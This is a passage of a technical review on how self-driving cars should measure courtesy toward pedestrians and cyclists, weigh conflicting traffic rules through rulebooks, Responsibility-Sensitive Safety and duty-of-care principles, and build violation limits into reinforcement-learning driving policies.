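Other measures use time. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving the crossing point and the other reaching it, whoever goes first. *A Real-time Evaluation Framework for Pedestrian's Potential Risk at Non-Signalized Intersections* (2024) cites a classification in which a gap under 5 s is a conflict and a gap under 1.2 s is a dangerous conflict. A related measure, the minimum time gap, is based on how long the car would need to reach the pedestrian's line at its current speed. It is the shortest such time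 while she is in the car's path.

Camara and Fox add a "crash zone", the distance within which a car can no longer stop:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*),

where *v* is its speed, *t* its reaction time, *μ* the friction between tyres and road, and *g* gravity. The last row of the table assumes a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s².

| Measure | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the line as she steps clear | 2.3 m (social zone) | 0.6 m (personal zone) |
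| Post-encroachment time | 1.9 s, if it sets off as soon as it has stopped | 0.4 s |
| Minimum time gap | 1.4 s | 0.3 s |
| Time she spends in its path while it is too close to stop | None | 0.7 s |

Car B ranks above car C on all four measures. The last is the best reason for this ranking, because only car B could have stopped before the line if the pedestrian had tripped with a metre left to walk.

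The thresholds are less convincing. Car B counts as a conflict under the 5 s limit even though it stopped for her. Its minimum time gap is well below the median of 2.84 s in *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (2020), which treats that median as a gap most people find safe and comfortable. But the median describes the gaps people ended up with, and some of those people may have been uncomfortable. Still, the comparison suggests car B should have braked earlier.

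Distance alone can count against a car that did nothing, as when someone squeezes between two stationary cars in a queue and enters the intimate zone of both. Post-encroachment time relies on one party going first and the other following promptly. If a car frightens a pedestrian into waiting an extra three seconds after it has passed, the measured time increases and the encounter looks safer. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) calculated post-encroachment time only when the pedestrian crossed in front of the vehicle, and used time to collision for other encounters.

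The right gap may also depend on who seems to be driving. In *Perceived Safety and Comfort of Pedestrian Interactions with Self-driving Vehicles*, Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2023) showed 1,133 people in British Columbia eight clips of cars at crosswalks and told them that half the cars were self-driving, although humans drove them all. About 41% of the population rated the supposedly self-driving cars as less safe and comfortable, and 34% rated them as more so. The team estimated that self-driving cars would have to leave a gap 3.7 s longer than human drivers do to offset this bias for 85% of people.

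### Who raised the risk?

Lyu, Luo and Dolan, in *Risk-based Socially-Compliant Behavior Planning for Autonomous Driving*, wanted to know which of two vehicles is accountable when the danger between them suddenly rises. They defined the risk between them as

*L* = −*ḣ* − *γh* − *c*,

where *h* is the squared distance between the vehicles minus the square of a safe distance, *ḣ* is its rate of change, *γ* reflects how aggressively they drive, and *c* is a constant. The risk is high when two vehicles are close and approaching fast. Each vehicle's accountability is the rate at which its own movement raises *L*, and the one with the higher value is responsible.

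For a car and a pedestrian on paths that cross at a right angle, with *γ* = 1, the formula reduces to 2*v*(*d* − *v*) for each, where *v* is that road user's speed and *d* is their distance from the crossing point. Suppose a pedestrian steps out against a red light, 4 m from the middle of the car's path, when the car is 15 m from the crossing point and travelling at 10 m/s. The car scores 100 and the pedestrian scores about 7. The formula has no term for who had priority, so the car is accountable mainly because it is faster.

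Close to the crossing point, the formula errs in the other direction. Once the car is less than a second away, *d* − *v* is negative, so its approach seems to lower the risk. When the pedestrian reaches car A's path, the car is 5 m from the line and scores −100, while she scores about +0.3. She therefore becomes the accountable party just as the car cuts her off. At the same moment in their own encounters, car B scores 42 and car C 35, so the more courteous car comes out slightly worse. A larger *γ* shrinks the region where this happens but doesn't remove it.

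Lyu and colleagues designed the measure for motorways and demonstrated it in three simulated examples without pedestrians. In one, a car speeds up behind a truck, and the truck moves over to let it pass. Their planner makes such corrections only when the other vehicle raised the risk. If the ego vehicle raised it, for example by changing lanes to reach an exit, the planner treats the manoeuvre as necessary and does not correct it. An index of courtesy needs to focus instead on risk that the ego vehicle creates, as car C did.

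### A car that always gives way

A planner that only minimises discourtesy can do so by never going first. Camara and Fox argue that pedestrians who learn this will step out every time, and that the car will make no progress on a busy street. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

Their answer is a game called Sequential Chicken. A car and a pedestrian approach the same point along rows of squares, and on each turn both choose at once whether to move one square or two. Each loses a little for every turn of delay and much more for a crash. If *y* and *x* are their distances from the point, the value of their position is the value of a game with four possible outcomes:

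| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2) |
| **Car fast** | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2) |

A computer can solve this by working backwards from the end. When the car and the pedestrian are equally far away, each should yield with a probability that rises as they get closer but never reaches certainty. A small chance of a crash therefore remains, which gives the pedestrian a reason to let the car through sometimes.

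Camara and Fox call deliberately causing crashes unethical, and propose replacing them with smaller, more frequent penalties, such as driving into a pedestrian's personal space. Car C's close pass is such a penalty, so behavior that the previous measures count as discourteous becomes a way to keep traffic moving. Camara and Fox admit that the legal status of these penalties is unclear and that engineers have almost no precedent for deliberately harming members of the public. Their model also raises a fairness problem, because it says that whoever would suffer more in a crash should yield more often, which favors heavy vehicles over people on foot.

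*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested the game of chicken with a real vehicle and 27 people, who each crossed its path 20 times. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments. The model fitted their behaviour best when a "crash" was only as bad for them as a three-second delay, which suggests that they were avoiding an uncomfortable moment more than an injury. That is unsurprising, since the vehicle moved at 0.2 m/s and a safety operator could stop it. The operator made three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said that they had been testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive. Three stops are few, but they are direct evidence that some people exploit a vehicle they know will stop.

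Too much courtesy causes trouble even when nobody exploits it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, had 96 people play 3,456 rounds of a crossing game, with one player as the driver and the other as the pedestrian. They calculated each player's social value orientation, expressed as an angle, throughout. In the smoothest rounds, the two angles quickly reached a sum of about 90°, because one player claimed the crossing and the other gave way. The sum was lower when both raced and higher when both held back. By this standard, no single angle is always courteous, since a car at 90° suits a pedestrian who wants to go but frustrates one who is waiting for the car.

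### When people misread a car's caution

A pedestrian mostly judges a car's intentions by how it moves. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a study in which 50 people watched videos of cars with hidden drivers. Their willingness to cross depended mainly on whether the car yielded, while their own assertiveness and the car's apparent automation had no significant effect. This makes car C risky, because pedestrians can easily mistake it for car B. A pedestrian who expects it to stop and so takes her time would still be in its path when it arrives.

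Drivers behind the car can misread it too. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of Californian incidents that found human drivers had rear-ended the autonomous vehicle in 57% of crashes, often because it did something they didn't expect. This evidence is only suggestive about yielding, since the figure covers all kinds of manoeuvre and comes without a rate for human drivers to compare it with.

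Heymann and Degani would remove the ambiguity with a signalling protocol. A pedestrian in a marked waiting zone may cross only once every approaching car has displayed a commitment to stop, and must then cross without dawdling. The protocol would prevent both the standoff and the exploitation, but it takes away the pedestrian's unconditional priority and assumes that everyone, including children and visitors, knows the signals.

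### Whose customs?

Heymann and Degani give no data for their claim that yielding customs vary by country, and the experiments don't settle whether they do. Pedestrians went first in most conflicts over priority with Soni and Fox's vehicle in Britain, while in the game run by Yang and colleagues, who work mainly in Beijing, the vehicle tended to go first even from equal starting positions. The difference could easily come from the set-ups, because one vehicle moved slower than walking pace and the other appeared only on a screen.

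Copying local custom would also copy its pattern of who has to wait. In the game, the pedestrian lost 150 points in a collision and the driver lost 100, which helps explain why pedestrians held back. Yang and colleagues treat recognising such advantages as one of three principles of human coordination. An index built on that principle would give cars credit for going first because pedestrians have more to lose in a collision. AI players that followed all three principles scored 43% more in total than pairs of humans. But total points measure how smoothly the two players share the crossing, so a society in which pedestrians always wait could score well.

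A better approach is to use local custom to interpret behaviour, and to decide separately who should bear the delay. Custom is a good guide to how early a car must slow for people to take it as an offer to yield, or how small a gap feels threatening. Where drivers rarely stop for a pedestrian between parked cars, a car that does stop should brake earlier and more obviously, because neither the pedestrian nor the driver behind expects it. But that local habit is a poor reason to score a car as courteous for driving past the pedestrian.

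## What should the car do when rules conflict or others break them?

A car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The lane is 3.5 m wide, the car is 1.8 m wide, and the cyclist takes up the metre nearest the kerb. If the car passes within its lane, it can leave a gap of at most 0.7 m. To leave 1.5 m, it has to cross the line by 0.8 m. It can also stay behind the cyclist, perhaps for a long time.

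In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) point out that ethical models for automated vehicles often focus on rare, high-stakes dilemmas and neglect routine decisions such as overtaking a cyclist. A violation index can score how badly each option breaks each rule, but the car also needs a way to weigh breaches of different rules against each other.

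### Rulebooks

A rulebook is a set of driving rules, each with a violation score, and an order of priority among them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A score of 0 means full compliance. The scores also have to guide a car that can't comply, so the score for a rule against hitting people might be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A car that can't avoid a collision would then still slow down as much as possible.

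Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule *r*,

*r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*) → some higher-ranked rule *r′* has *r′*(*x*) < *r′*(*y*).

Outcome *x* may do worse than outcome *y* on one rule only if it does better on a more important rule. The car picks an outcome that no other outcome beats.

Suppose the car's rulebook ranks keeping clearance first, not crossing the solid line second and avoiding delay third. The usual alternative to ranking is a weighted sum, which in this example adds 10 penalty points per metre of missing clearance, 5 per metre over the line and 0.2 per second of delay.

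| Option | Missing clearance | Distance over the line | Delay | Place by strict priority | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass within the lane | 0.8 m | 0 | 0 | 3rd | 8 |
| Pass over the line | 0 | 0.8 m | 0 | 2nd | 4 |
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 30 s | 1st | 6 |

Strict priority keeps the car behind the cyclist because only that option satisfies both higher-priority rules, whereas the weighted sum has it cross the line. If the cyclist were going to turn off in 10 s, staying behind would add only 2 penalty points and the two methods would agree.

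The disagreement matters more when oncoming traffic prevents the car from crossing the line. Under the weighted sum, the car then weighs a close pass, at 8 points, against waiting, and squeezes past the cyclist once the expected delay exceeds 40 s. A higher weight on clearance would only raise that threshold, since a long enough delay outweighs any fixed penalty. Under strict priority, the car never makes the close pass to save time.

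But strict priority also produces absurd behaviour, because the car would follow the cyclist for an hour rather than cross the line of an empty road by a centimetre. Ranking delay above line-crossing fixes this, since the car then crosses when it has full clearance and waits when it doesn't. However, it would also cross to save a single second.

A rulebook can leave some priorities open. If it ranks clearance above the other two rules but doesn't rank those against each other, crossing and waiting are both preferred to the close pass, but neither is preferred to the other. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage because it leaves developers free where the choice doesn't matter. They proved that a developer can later rank two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank into one score, or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any existing preference.

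They also tried both orders on the planner of a research car that had to pass a stationary vehicle. The planned path crossed the lane boundary when clearance came first, but stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle when lane keeping came first. The software and the scores were otherwise the same, so a car can score very well on the indices and still treat people badly if its rules are in the wrong order.

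### Planning with a strict order

Strict priority is awkward to compute because a tiny difference on one rule can outweigh a large difference on a less important one. Halder and colleagues give the example of two trajectories that score 3.005 and 3.006 on the more important rule, and 100 and 2 on the next, where lower is better. The first trajectory wins because of the 0.001 difference on the more important rule. With their severity levels, described earlier, nearly equal violations count as equal.

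The levels also let a planner turn the whole order into one number. In their example of a broken-down vehicle blocking the lane, avoiding a collision comes first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. The highest levels are 1, 6 and 3, and the cost is

32 × collision level + 4 × progress level + lane level.

The penalty is 5 for passing the vehicle and returning to the lane, 6 or 7 for passing without returning, depending on how far the car strays, and 20 for staying in the lane with little progress. A collision carries a penalty of at least 32. The penalty is a weighted sum, but the levels are capped so that the worst possible lane violation (3) never outweighs one level of progress (4). Planners without such caps can only approximate a priority order by using very unequal penalties.

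The drawback of grouping violations into levels is some loss of precision on the important rules. If one level covered every shortfall in clearance from just above 0 to 20 cm, a car that had to come 1 cm too close to a cyclist could come 20 cm too close with no added penalty.

Halder and colleagues tested the planner with 12 ranked rules in 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic situations for testing planners. The planner took 0.38 s on average. The standard method, which optimises one rule at a time while holding earlier results fixed, took 4.9 s and found no solution in 51.3% of scenarios. Where both methods succeeded, their plans were almost equally good. The planner would still be too slow for a real road, because the simulated car in the team's detailed example made a new plan every 0.2 s.

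In that example, the car wants to turn left at a busy intersection while an ambulance approaches from behind. It moves right, partly out of its lane, because the rule on ambulances outranks the rule on lane keeping. It then returns to its lane, prepares to cross, and brakes hard when an impatient driver cuts in.

The same order puts lane keeping above giving way at intersections, so a car that could satisfy only one of these rules would enter the intersection ahead of a vehicle with priority rather than leave its lane. That choice is questionable, and a faster solver would not change it. None of the 12 rules concerns crosswalks.

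### Games in which everyone has a rulebook

Halder and colleagues' planner predicts that other vehicles will keep their present speed and direction, so it did not predict what the impatient driver did. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that plans for several vehicles that respond to one another. "Posetal" means that each player's goals are partially ordered by priority.

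Their test case comes from shipping, where the collision regulations cover only encounters between two vessels. A vessel must hold its course while another overtakes it, and must turn to starboard to give way to one crossing from its right. If both happen at once, it can't obey both rules. The regulations put avoiding a collision first but don't specify which of the other two duties to break.

In one framework for vessels, a regulator ranks general concerns, such as avoiding collisions and giving way, but leaves some unranked. Software then derives each vessel's priorities for a given encounter. An operator may set priorities that the regulator left open and add private goals below the legal ones, but may not override the regulator's order.

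The software looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no vessel could do better by changing only its own plan. Lercher and colleagues call a set of plans legal if each vessel breaks the rules as little as possible, given what the others do. They proved that private refinements can remove equilibria but never create new ones, so an operator's private goals can't make an illegal set of plans an equilibrium.

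They tried this on seven encounters of two to four vessels. For every violation in the chosen plans, they could certify that a conflicting rule of higher or unranked priority had forced it, or that no available manoeuvre would have satisfied the violated rule. Using only public information, they also identified every vessel that departed from the legal order.

An examiner on the road could use the same kind of check to distinguish a car that crossed a line to give a cyclist room from one that just drifted over. The planning method is harder to apply to road traffic because it requires the vessels to exchange proposed plans, which pedestrians and human drivers can't do. One of its two protocols may also need an exhaustive search, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of participants.

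### Right of way is given, not taken

People on the road often ignore right-of-way rules, as when a driver runs a red light or a pedestrian steps out while cars have a green one. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model covers such cases with its principle that right of way is given, not taken.

The principle is one of four in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The others are to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, to leave cars alongside enough room to respond, and to be cautious where something blocks the view. The safe distance behind another car is

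*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *ρ* its response time. The formula assumes that this car accelerates at up to *a* before it responds and then brakes at *b* or harder. The car in front is travelling at *u* and brakes at no more than *c*.

A situation is dangerous when the distances between road users are unsafe both along and across the road. Each road user then has a "proper response", usually to brake after the response time. If they collide, the responsibility lies with whoever failed to make the proper response, which may be both of them.

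Where two routes cross, the road user without priority must generally be able to stop before entering the other's route. The road user with priority may drive normally unless someone has already entered their route at a safe distance ahead.

Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light while a car approaches at 10 m/s on a green light. With *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s² and *b* = 4 m/s², the car's safe distance from a fixed point is 20.4 m. The car must brake for her if she steps out 25 m ahead, but under the model, the car is not responsible for hitting her if she steps out 15 m ahead.

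Yet a car that didn't accelerate and braked at 8 m/s² after half a second would need only about 11 m to stop. So whether the formula protects her depends on the value of *b*. With *b* = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 12.8 m and the car has to stop for her. The paper leaves such values to regulation and suggests they could differ between human and automated drivers and between dry and icy roads.

### Common sense instead of national law

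An obvious criticism is that the model is not based on any country's law. The paper acknowledges this and describes the model as a formal version of common-sense judgement about who caused an accident. But common sense can be stricter or more lenient than the law.

In the 15 m case, the car may drive normally under the model because it had priority and the pedestrian stepped out too late. California law still requires the driver to take due care, so a driver who could have stopped but didn't try would probably be in breach. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority over vehicles under the model, but the British priority rules give none to the woman waiting between parked cars.

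A defender could reply that priority is an input to the model, so a programmer can load each country's rules and use the formulas only for distances and responses. This is a good reply, but the model then only calculates when a car must brake, and someone else must decide who should go first. The model also assigns responsibility only after a collision, so it assigns none if the pedestrian jumps back in time.

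### Starting from the duty of care

According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, the engineer Chris Gerdes and collaborators at Ford began by asking whether Ford's corporate policy of always following the law applied to automated driving, and when a vehicle might ethically break a traffic law. Their paper, *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), answers that American law already resolves most such conflicts if developers look beyond the traffic code.

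American drivers owe other road users a duty of care, which means taking reasonable care not to harm them. The courts also recognise a defence of necessity. In Florida, for example, it can excuse a violation that avoided a real and imminent harm, if the driver had no reasonable alternative and the harm avoided outweighed the harm caused. In *Leming v. Texas*, a court wrote that a driver commits no offence by leaving a lane when this is a prudent way to avoid a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane.

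D'Amato and colleagues turn this into four principles:

- **0.** The vehicle keeps its duty of care to every road user and may not breach the duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- **1.** It may break a traffic rule to avoid an imminent collision if no lawful manoeuvre would do so, obeying would cause greater harm, and the manoeuvre breaches no duty to anyone else.
- **2A.** Otherwise it obeys explicit rules.
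- **2B.** Where a rule requires judgement, it may choose the reading that helps traffic move, as long as the risk is reasonable.

A planner applies them by surrounding the car with three zones. Entering the outermost zone may make the ride uncomfortable. The middle zone marks the minimum distance that satisfies the duty of care, and entering the innermost zone means a collision.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the car's lane on a road with a double yellow line, and braking alone won't prevent a collision. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the line and returns. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

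The principles suggest that the car should wait behind the cyclist described at the start of this section. The car can slow down, so no collision is imminent and Principle 1 doesn't apply. If the law explicitly bans crossing the line, Principle 2A requires the car to stay behind the cyclist. If the law allows drivers to cross to get around an "obstruction", Principle 2B might let the car pass, but someone has to decide whether a moving cyclist counts as one. D'Amato and colleagues use the example of a double-parked vehicle, which is much easier to classify.

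### The oncoming driver

The ban on involving a third person is the most debatable part of the proposal. D'Amato and colleagues defend it by arguing that people have rights that a car may not violate to improve the total outcome. This argument is persuasive when the alternative is a head-on crash. The ban also means the car does not have to predict injuries several seconds ahead, which they considered beyond the technology of the time.

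It is less persuasive when the third person would only have to brake. The middle zone is larger than the innermost one, so a vehicle can enter it without being hit. Suppose swerving would save the pedestrian and make the oncoming driver brake hard, but cause no collision. If the swerve brought that driver into the middle zone, Principle 0 would still forbid it, even though the pedestrian would then be hit.

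D'Amato and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that too large a zone could rule out workable escapes, and they consider the following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety much larger than the duty of care requires. They also say that a 2018 version of that model requires a car to avoid people who break the rules if it can do so without coming too close to others. The two approaches are therefore closer than the 15 m case suggests, and much of the remaining difference is in the size of the zones.

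Censi and colleagues showed that ranking collisions by fault can lead a car to choose a faster crash. They gave their planner false data in which two vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, moving towards the car. The car could not avoid both. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit more slowly. When collisions that were the car's fault ranked as worse than those others caused, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, which protected the company from liability.

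### Who should set the order?

Developers know best what their cars can do, but they have an interest in favoring passengers, who are their customers, over other road users. For example, passing a cyclist closely saves the passenger time but puts the cyclist at risk. Censi and colleagues, who were developers themselves, wrote that engineers should not choose the priorities that concern safety and liability. They wanted national or global regulations to set these after public debate, and manufacturers to set the rest.

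This division would be a lot of work for regulators. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in 2019, but Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. A partial order helps because a regulator can rank the important groups first. In Lercher and colleagues' framework, a regulator can also add priorities later, and the software reports a cycle if the new ones contradict the old.

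Courts already decide whether a violation was necessary, but only after the event. D'Amato and colleagues note that few traffic cases reach an appeal and that a ruling binds only its own state. A developer who needs to know whether keeping clearance takes priority over not crossing a solid line may find no ruling. Gerdes argues in *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles* that society has already set the standard through what it expects of human drivers. That may be true of the standard of care, but developers still have some freedom in deciding how many metres are "reasonable".

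It is probably best for regulators to rank the rules that protect people outside the car, developers to fill in the rest, and courts to test the result. Regulators would then have to be careful about exceptions. If every legal rule outranks the passenger's time, as in Lercher and colleagues' framework, the car must follow the cyclist for as long as the solid line lasts, because waiting is the only option that breaks no law. A regulator who finds this excessive should add an exception to the rule about the line, such as one for passing a slow cyclist when the opposite lane is clear. D'Amato and colleagues likewise want developers who think a rule hinders traffic without improving safety to raise it with regulators instead of programming their cars to ignore it.

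## How does the index enter the driving policy?

Developers can build a violation index into the driving policy as a penalty during training, a limit on average violations, or a filter on planned trajectories.

### A penalty is a price

Suppose aggressive driving earns 5 more points a trip than cautious driving because it is faster, but causes an average of 0.02 violations a trip, or one every 50 trips. Cautious driving causes none. Even a penalty of 100 points per violation lowers the aggressive policy's average score by only 100 × 0.02 = 2 points a trip. Aggressive driving is still 3 points ahead, so training favours it.

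Developers can instead set a limit with a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, in which the car's state and action at each step determine its reward and the odds of each possible next state. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and looks for the policy *π* that

maximises *J*(*π*) subject to *D*(*π*) ≤ *d*,

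where *J* is the expected total reward, *D* is the expected total cost and *d* is the budget. If each violation costs 1 and the budget is 0.01 per trip, always driving aggressively is ruled out however many points it earns.

| Policy | Points gained per trip | Expected violations per trip | Points after a penalty of 100 | Within a budget of 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
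| Aggressive on half of trips | 2.5 | 0.01 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Always aggressive | 5 | 0.02 | 3 | No |

The budget applies only to the average, so the car may still drive aggressively on half its trips, as the middle row shows.

A penalty above 250 would also remove the incentive to drive aggressively. But to choose the penalty, developers have to know both the gain and the violation rate, which change with traffic. If cutting in saves more time at rush hour and the gain rises to 10 points, the penalty has to exceed 500.

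Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same argument about machine learning in general. A penalty weight sets a trade-off between goals, so developers can find out what level of compliance it produces only by trial and error. In one experiment, a model had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights, and none came within a percentage point of the target. They then used the same 20 values as step sizes for a penalty that adjusts itself during training, and 15 of them reached the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked.

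They also argue that a stated limit makes developers more accountable. Lowering a penalty weight can look like routine tuning, but raising a budget from 0.01 to 0.02 violations is a visible change that a regulator can question. They accept that penalties suit preferences with no clear threshold. For driving, that would mean limiting violations of legal duties and using penalties to discourage most courtesy violations.

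### How training finds the price

The self-adjusting penalty is called a Lagrange multiplier, written *λ*. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

*J*(*π*) − *λ*(*D*(*π*) − *d*),

and after each round it updates the multiplier:

*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η*(*D*(*π*) − *d*)).

The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls while the policy is under budget. The step size *η* sets how fast the multiplier changes.

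In the example above, suppose that *λ* starts at 0 and *η* is 1,000. The aggressive policy exceeds its budget by 0.01, so *λ* rises by 10 each round. After 25 rounds it reaches 250, and soon the penalty outweighs the gain from aggressive driving. The policy becomes cautious and uses none of its budget, so *λ* falls until the gain outweighs the penalty again. The policy then keeps switching between the two, and the developers get whichever version is in place when training stops.

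Most training is less abrupt than this, but Ramirez and colleagues describe a simple problem in which the basic method never settles, and they fix it by damping the updates. They also note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means no policy can meet the constraint. That would happen if developers set a collision budget of zero and the simulation included pedestrians who leap out too late for any car to stop.

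### Squared and absolute penalties

Developers can also penalise only the amount by which the car breaks a limit. Suppose a car gains *b* points for every metre by which it intrudes on a cyclist's required clearance, and *s* is the size of the intrusion. With a squared penalty of weight *ρ*, the car's net gain is

*bs* − *ρs*².

The slope of this expression is *b* − 2*ρs*, so the net gain is highest where the slope is zero, at

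*s* = *b*/(2*ρ*).

If *b* is 2 and *ρ* is 10, the car passes 10 cm too close. Raising *ρ* to 100 reduces the intrusion to 1 cm, but no finite weight removes it. Because the intrusion is squared, the penalty for the first few millimetres is almost zero, while the gain is *b* per metre from the start.

With an absolute penalty, the net gain is

*bs* − *ρs* = (*b* − *ρ*)*s*.

The car gains nothing by intruding when *ρ* equals *b*. Above *b*, it loses points for every millimetre it intrudes, so its best choice is *s* = 0.

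*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves more generally that, for convex problems (which have no misleading local optima), an absolute penalty on the excess gives the same solution as the constraint if the penalty's weight is above the final Lagrange multiplier. That multiplier is 250 in the aggressive-driver example. With a penalty of 300 per violation above the budget, driving aggressively on all trips instead of half would gain 2.5 points but add a penalty of 3 points.

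*SafeRL-Kit* (2022) applied this idea to driving policies, replacing the unstable multiplier with one fixed weight. The weight still has to exceed the largest gain the car will ever get from a violation, which developers rarely know. Training a neural network is also not a convex problem, so the proof does not guarantee the result. Developers can't just choose an enormous weight, because large weights can make training erratic and the policy too cautious, according to *CSPO* (2026).

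Squared penalties spread unavoidable violations more evenly than absolute penalties do. Suppose a car has to pass between two cyclists and is 0.4 m short of room. An absolute penalty is 0.4*ρ* however the car divides the shortfall. A squared penalty is 0.16*ρ* if one cyclist bears all of it but 0.08*ρ* if they share it equally. Developers can add the two penalties, so that the absolute part removes avoidable intrusions and the squared part spreads the rest.

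### Rare but grave breaches

Suppose the cost measures severity and the budget is 0.1 per trip. Policy X has a cost of 0.1 on every trip because it always stops slightly over the line. Policy Y has no cost on 99 trips and a cost of 10 on the hundredth, when it drives straight at someone. Both average 0.1, so both are within budget.

A limit on tail risk can distinguish policy X from policy Y. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst trips, for example the worst 10%. Policy X has a CVaR of 0.1. For policy Y, the worst ten trips in a hundred include one with a cost of 10 and nine with no cost, so its CVaR is 1. A CVaR limit of 0.1 therefore allows policy X and rules out policy Y.

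Tetteh and Fleming (2026) test policies this way in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. They call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes is within the safety budget. They evaluated five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks to find policies that stay within the budget on average but exceed it in their worst episodes.

The choice of 10% matters because averaging over the worst 10% of trips can hide a rare breach. If policy Y drove at someone once in 1,000 trips instead of once in 100, its CVaR would fall to 0.1 and it would pass. Looking at only the worst 0.1% of trips would expose the breach, but that takes a lot of driving, because a breach that happens once in 1,000 trips is absent from about 90% of 100-trip tests.

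### Checking the plan before the car drives it

A budget is a soft constraint in practice, since a trained policy can exceed it on any given trip. The planner may never break a hard constraint, which developers usually enforce with a filter that checks each action or trajectory before the vehicle executes it. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* that soft constraints can permit violations, especially early in training or when conditions differ from those in training.

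*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of filter. One checks the policy's action against rules in linear temporal logic and switches to a rule-based emergency response if the action is unsafe. Others predict how nearby vehicles will move and replace risky actions, or look for the smallest change that makes an action safe. According to the survey, hard constraints are safer but more conservative.

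Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, combined a filter with a Lagrange multiplier for junctions without signals. The multiplier first trains the policy towards fairly safe actions. A neural network then estimates the future cost of each action, and if the estimate is above a threshold, the program looks for

the smallest ‖*a*new − *a*old‖ such that the estimated cost is within the threshold,

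where *a*old is the policy's action and *a*new is the repaired one. The program changes the action in small steps until the estimate is low enough or it reaches a maximum number of steps. In simulation, this reduced collisions and got cars across the junction more efficiently than the methods they compared it with.

But the constraint isn't guaranteed to hold, because the program can run out of steps before it finds a safe action, and the threshold applies to an estimate that can be wrong. To be cautious, the team trained two networks and used the higher estimate.

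A filter can also act too late. If a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 22 m to stop and the filter first detects a pedestrian on the crosswalk 10 m ahead, every available trajectory may break the rule. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) handles such cases by letting the permitted tail risk rise above zero and penalising the increase. The car still has a plan, but the hard limit is a penalty again. The car could instead use a rulebook to pick the least bad trajectory.

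Developers must also decide whether the policy learns from the filter's corrections. If it does not, it may keep approaching crosswalks too fast, with the filter braking hard each time. The car would stay behind the line but frighten people. Some surveyed systems feed blocked actions back into training so that the policy can learn to slow down earlier.

### A budget for the risk to other people

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a policy called EthicAR to limit the risk to everyone on the road. The policy chooses a target speed, a sideways position and how far ahead to plan, up to two seconds. Conventional control software then steers the car and adjusts its speed.

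The risk to each person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Harm lies between 0 and 1 and is given by

*H* = 1/(1 + *e*^(4.457 − 0.177Δ*v* − *c*)),

where Δ*v* is how much the collision changes that road user's speed and *c* is 0.244 for a side impact and −0.431 for one from behind. The lighter party's speed changes more. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist from behind at a closing speed of 10 m/s, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. If the formula takes speeds in metres per second, the harm is about 0.038 for the cyclist and 0.008 for the people in the car.

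The cyclist's harm is less than five times theirs, which seems far too low. The formula accounts for a cyclist's low mass but not for the lack of a vehicle body to protect the cyclist. Li and Okhrin chose to treat all road users equally, and they note that developers could give vulnerable users more weight.

The cost is the equally weighted sum of the average risk, the differences between people's risks, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. A Lagrange multiplier keeps the expected total cost within a limit of 0.6, 0.75 or 1.0. Because the cost is close to zero at most moments, training replays the rare dangerous moments more often.

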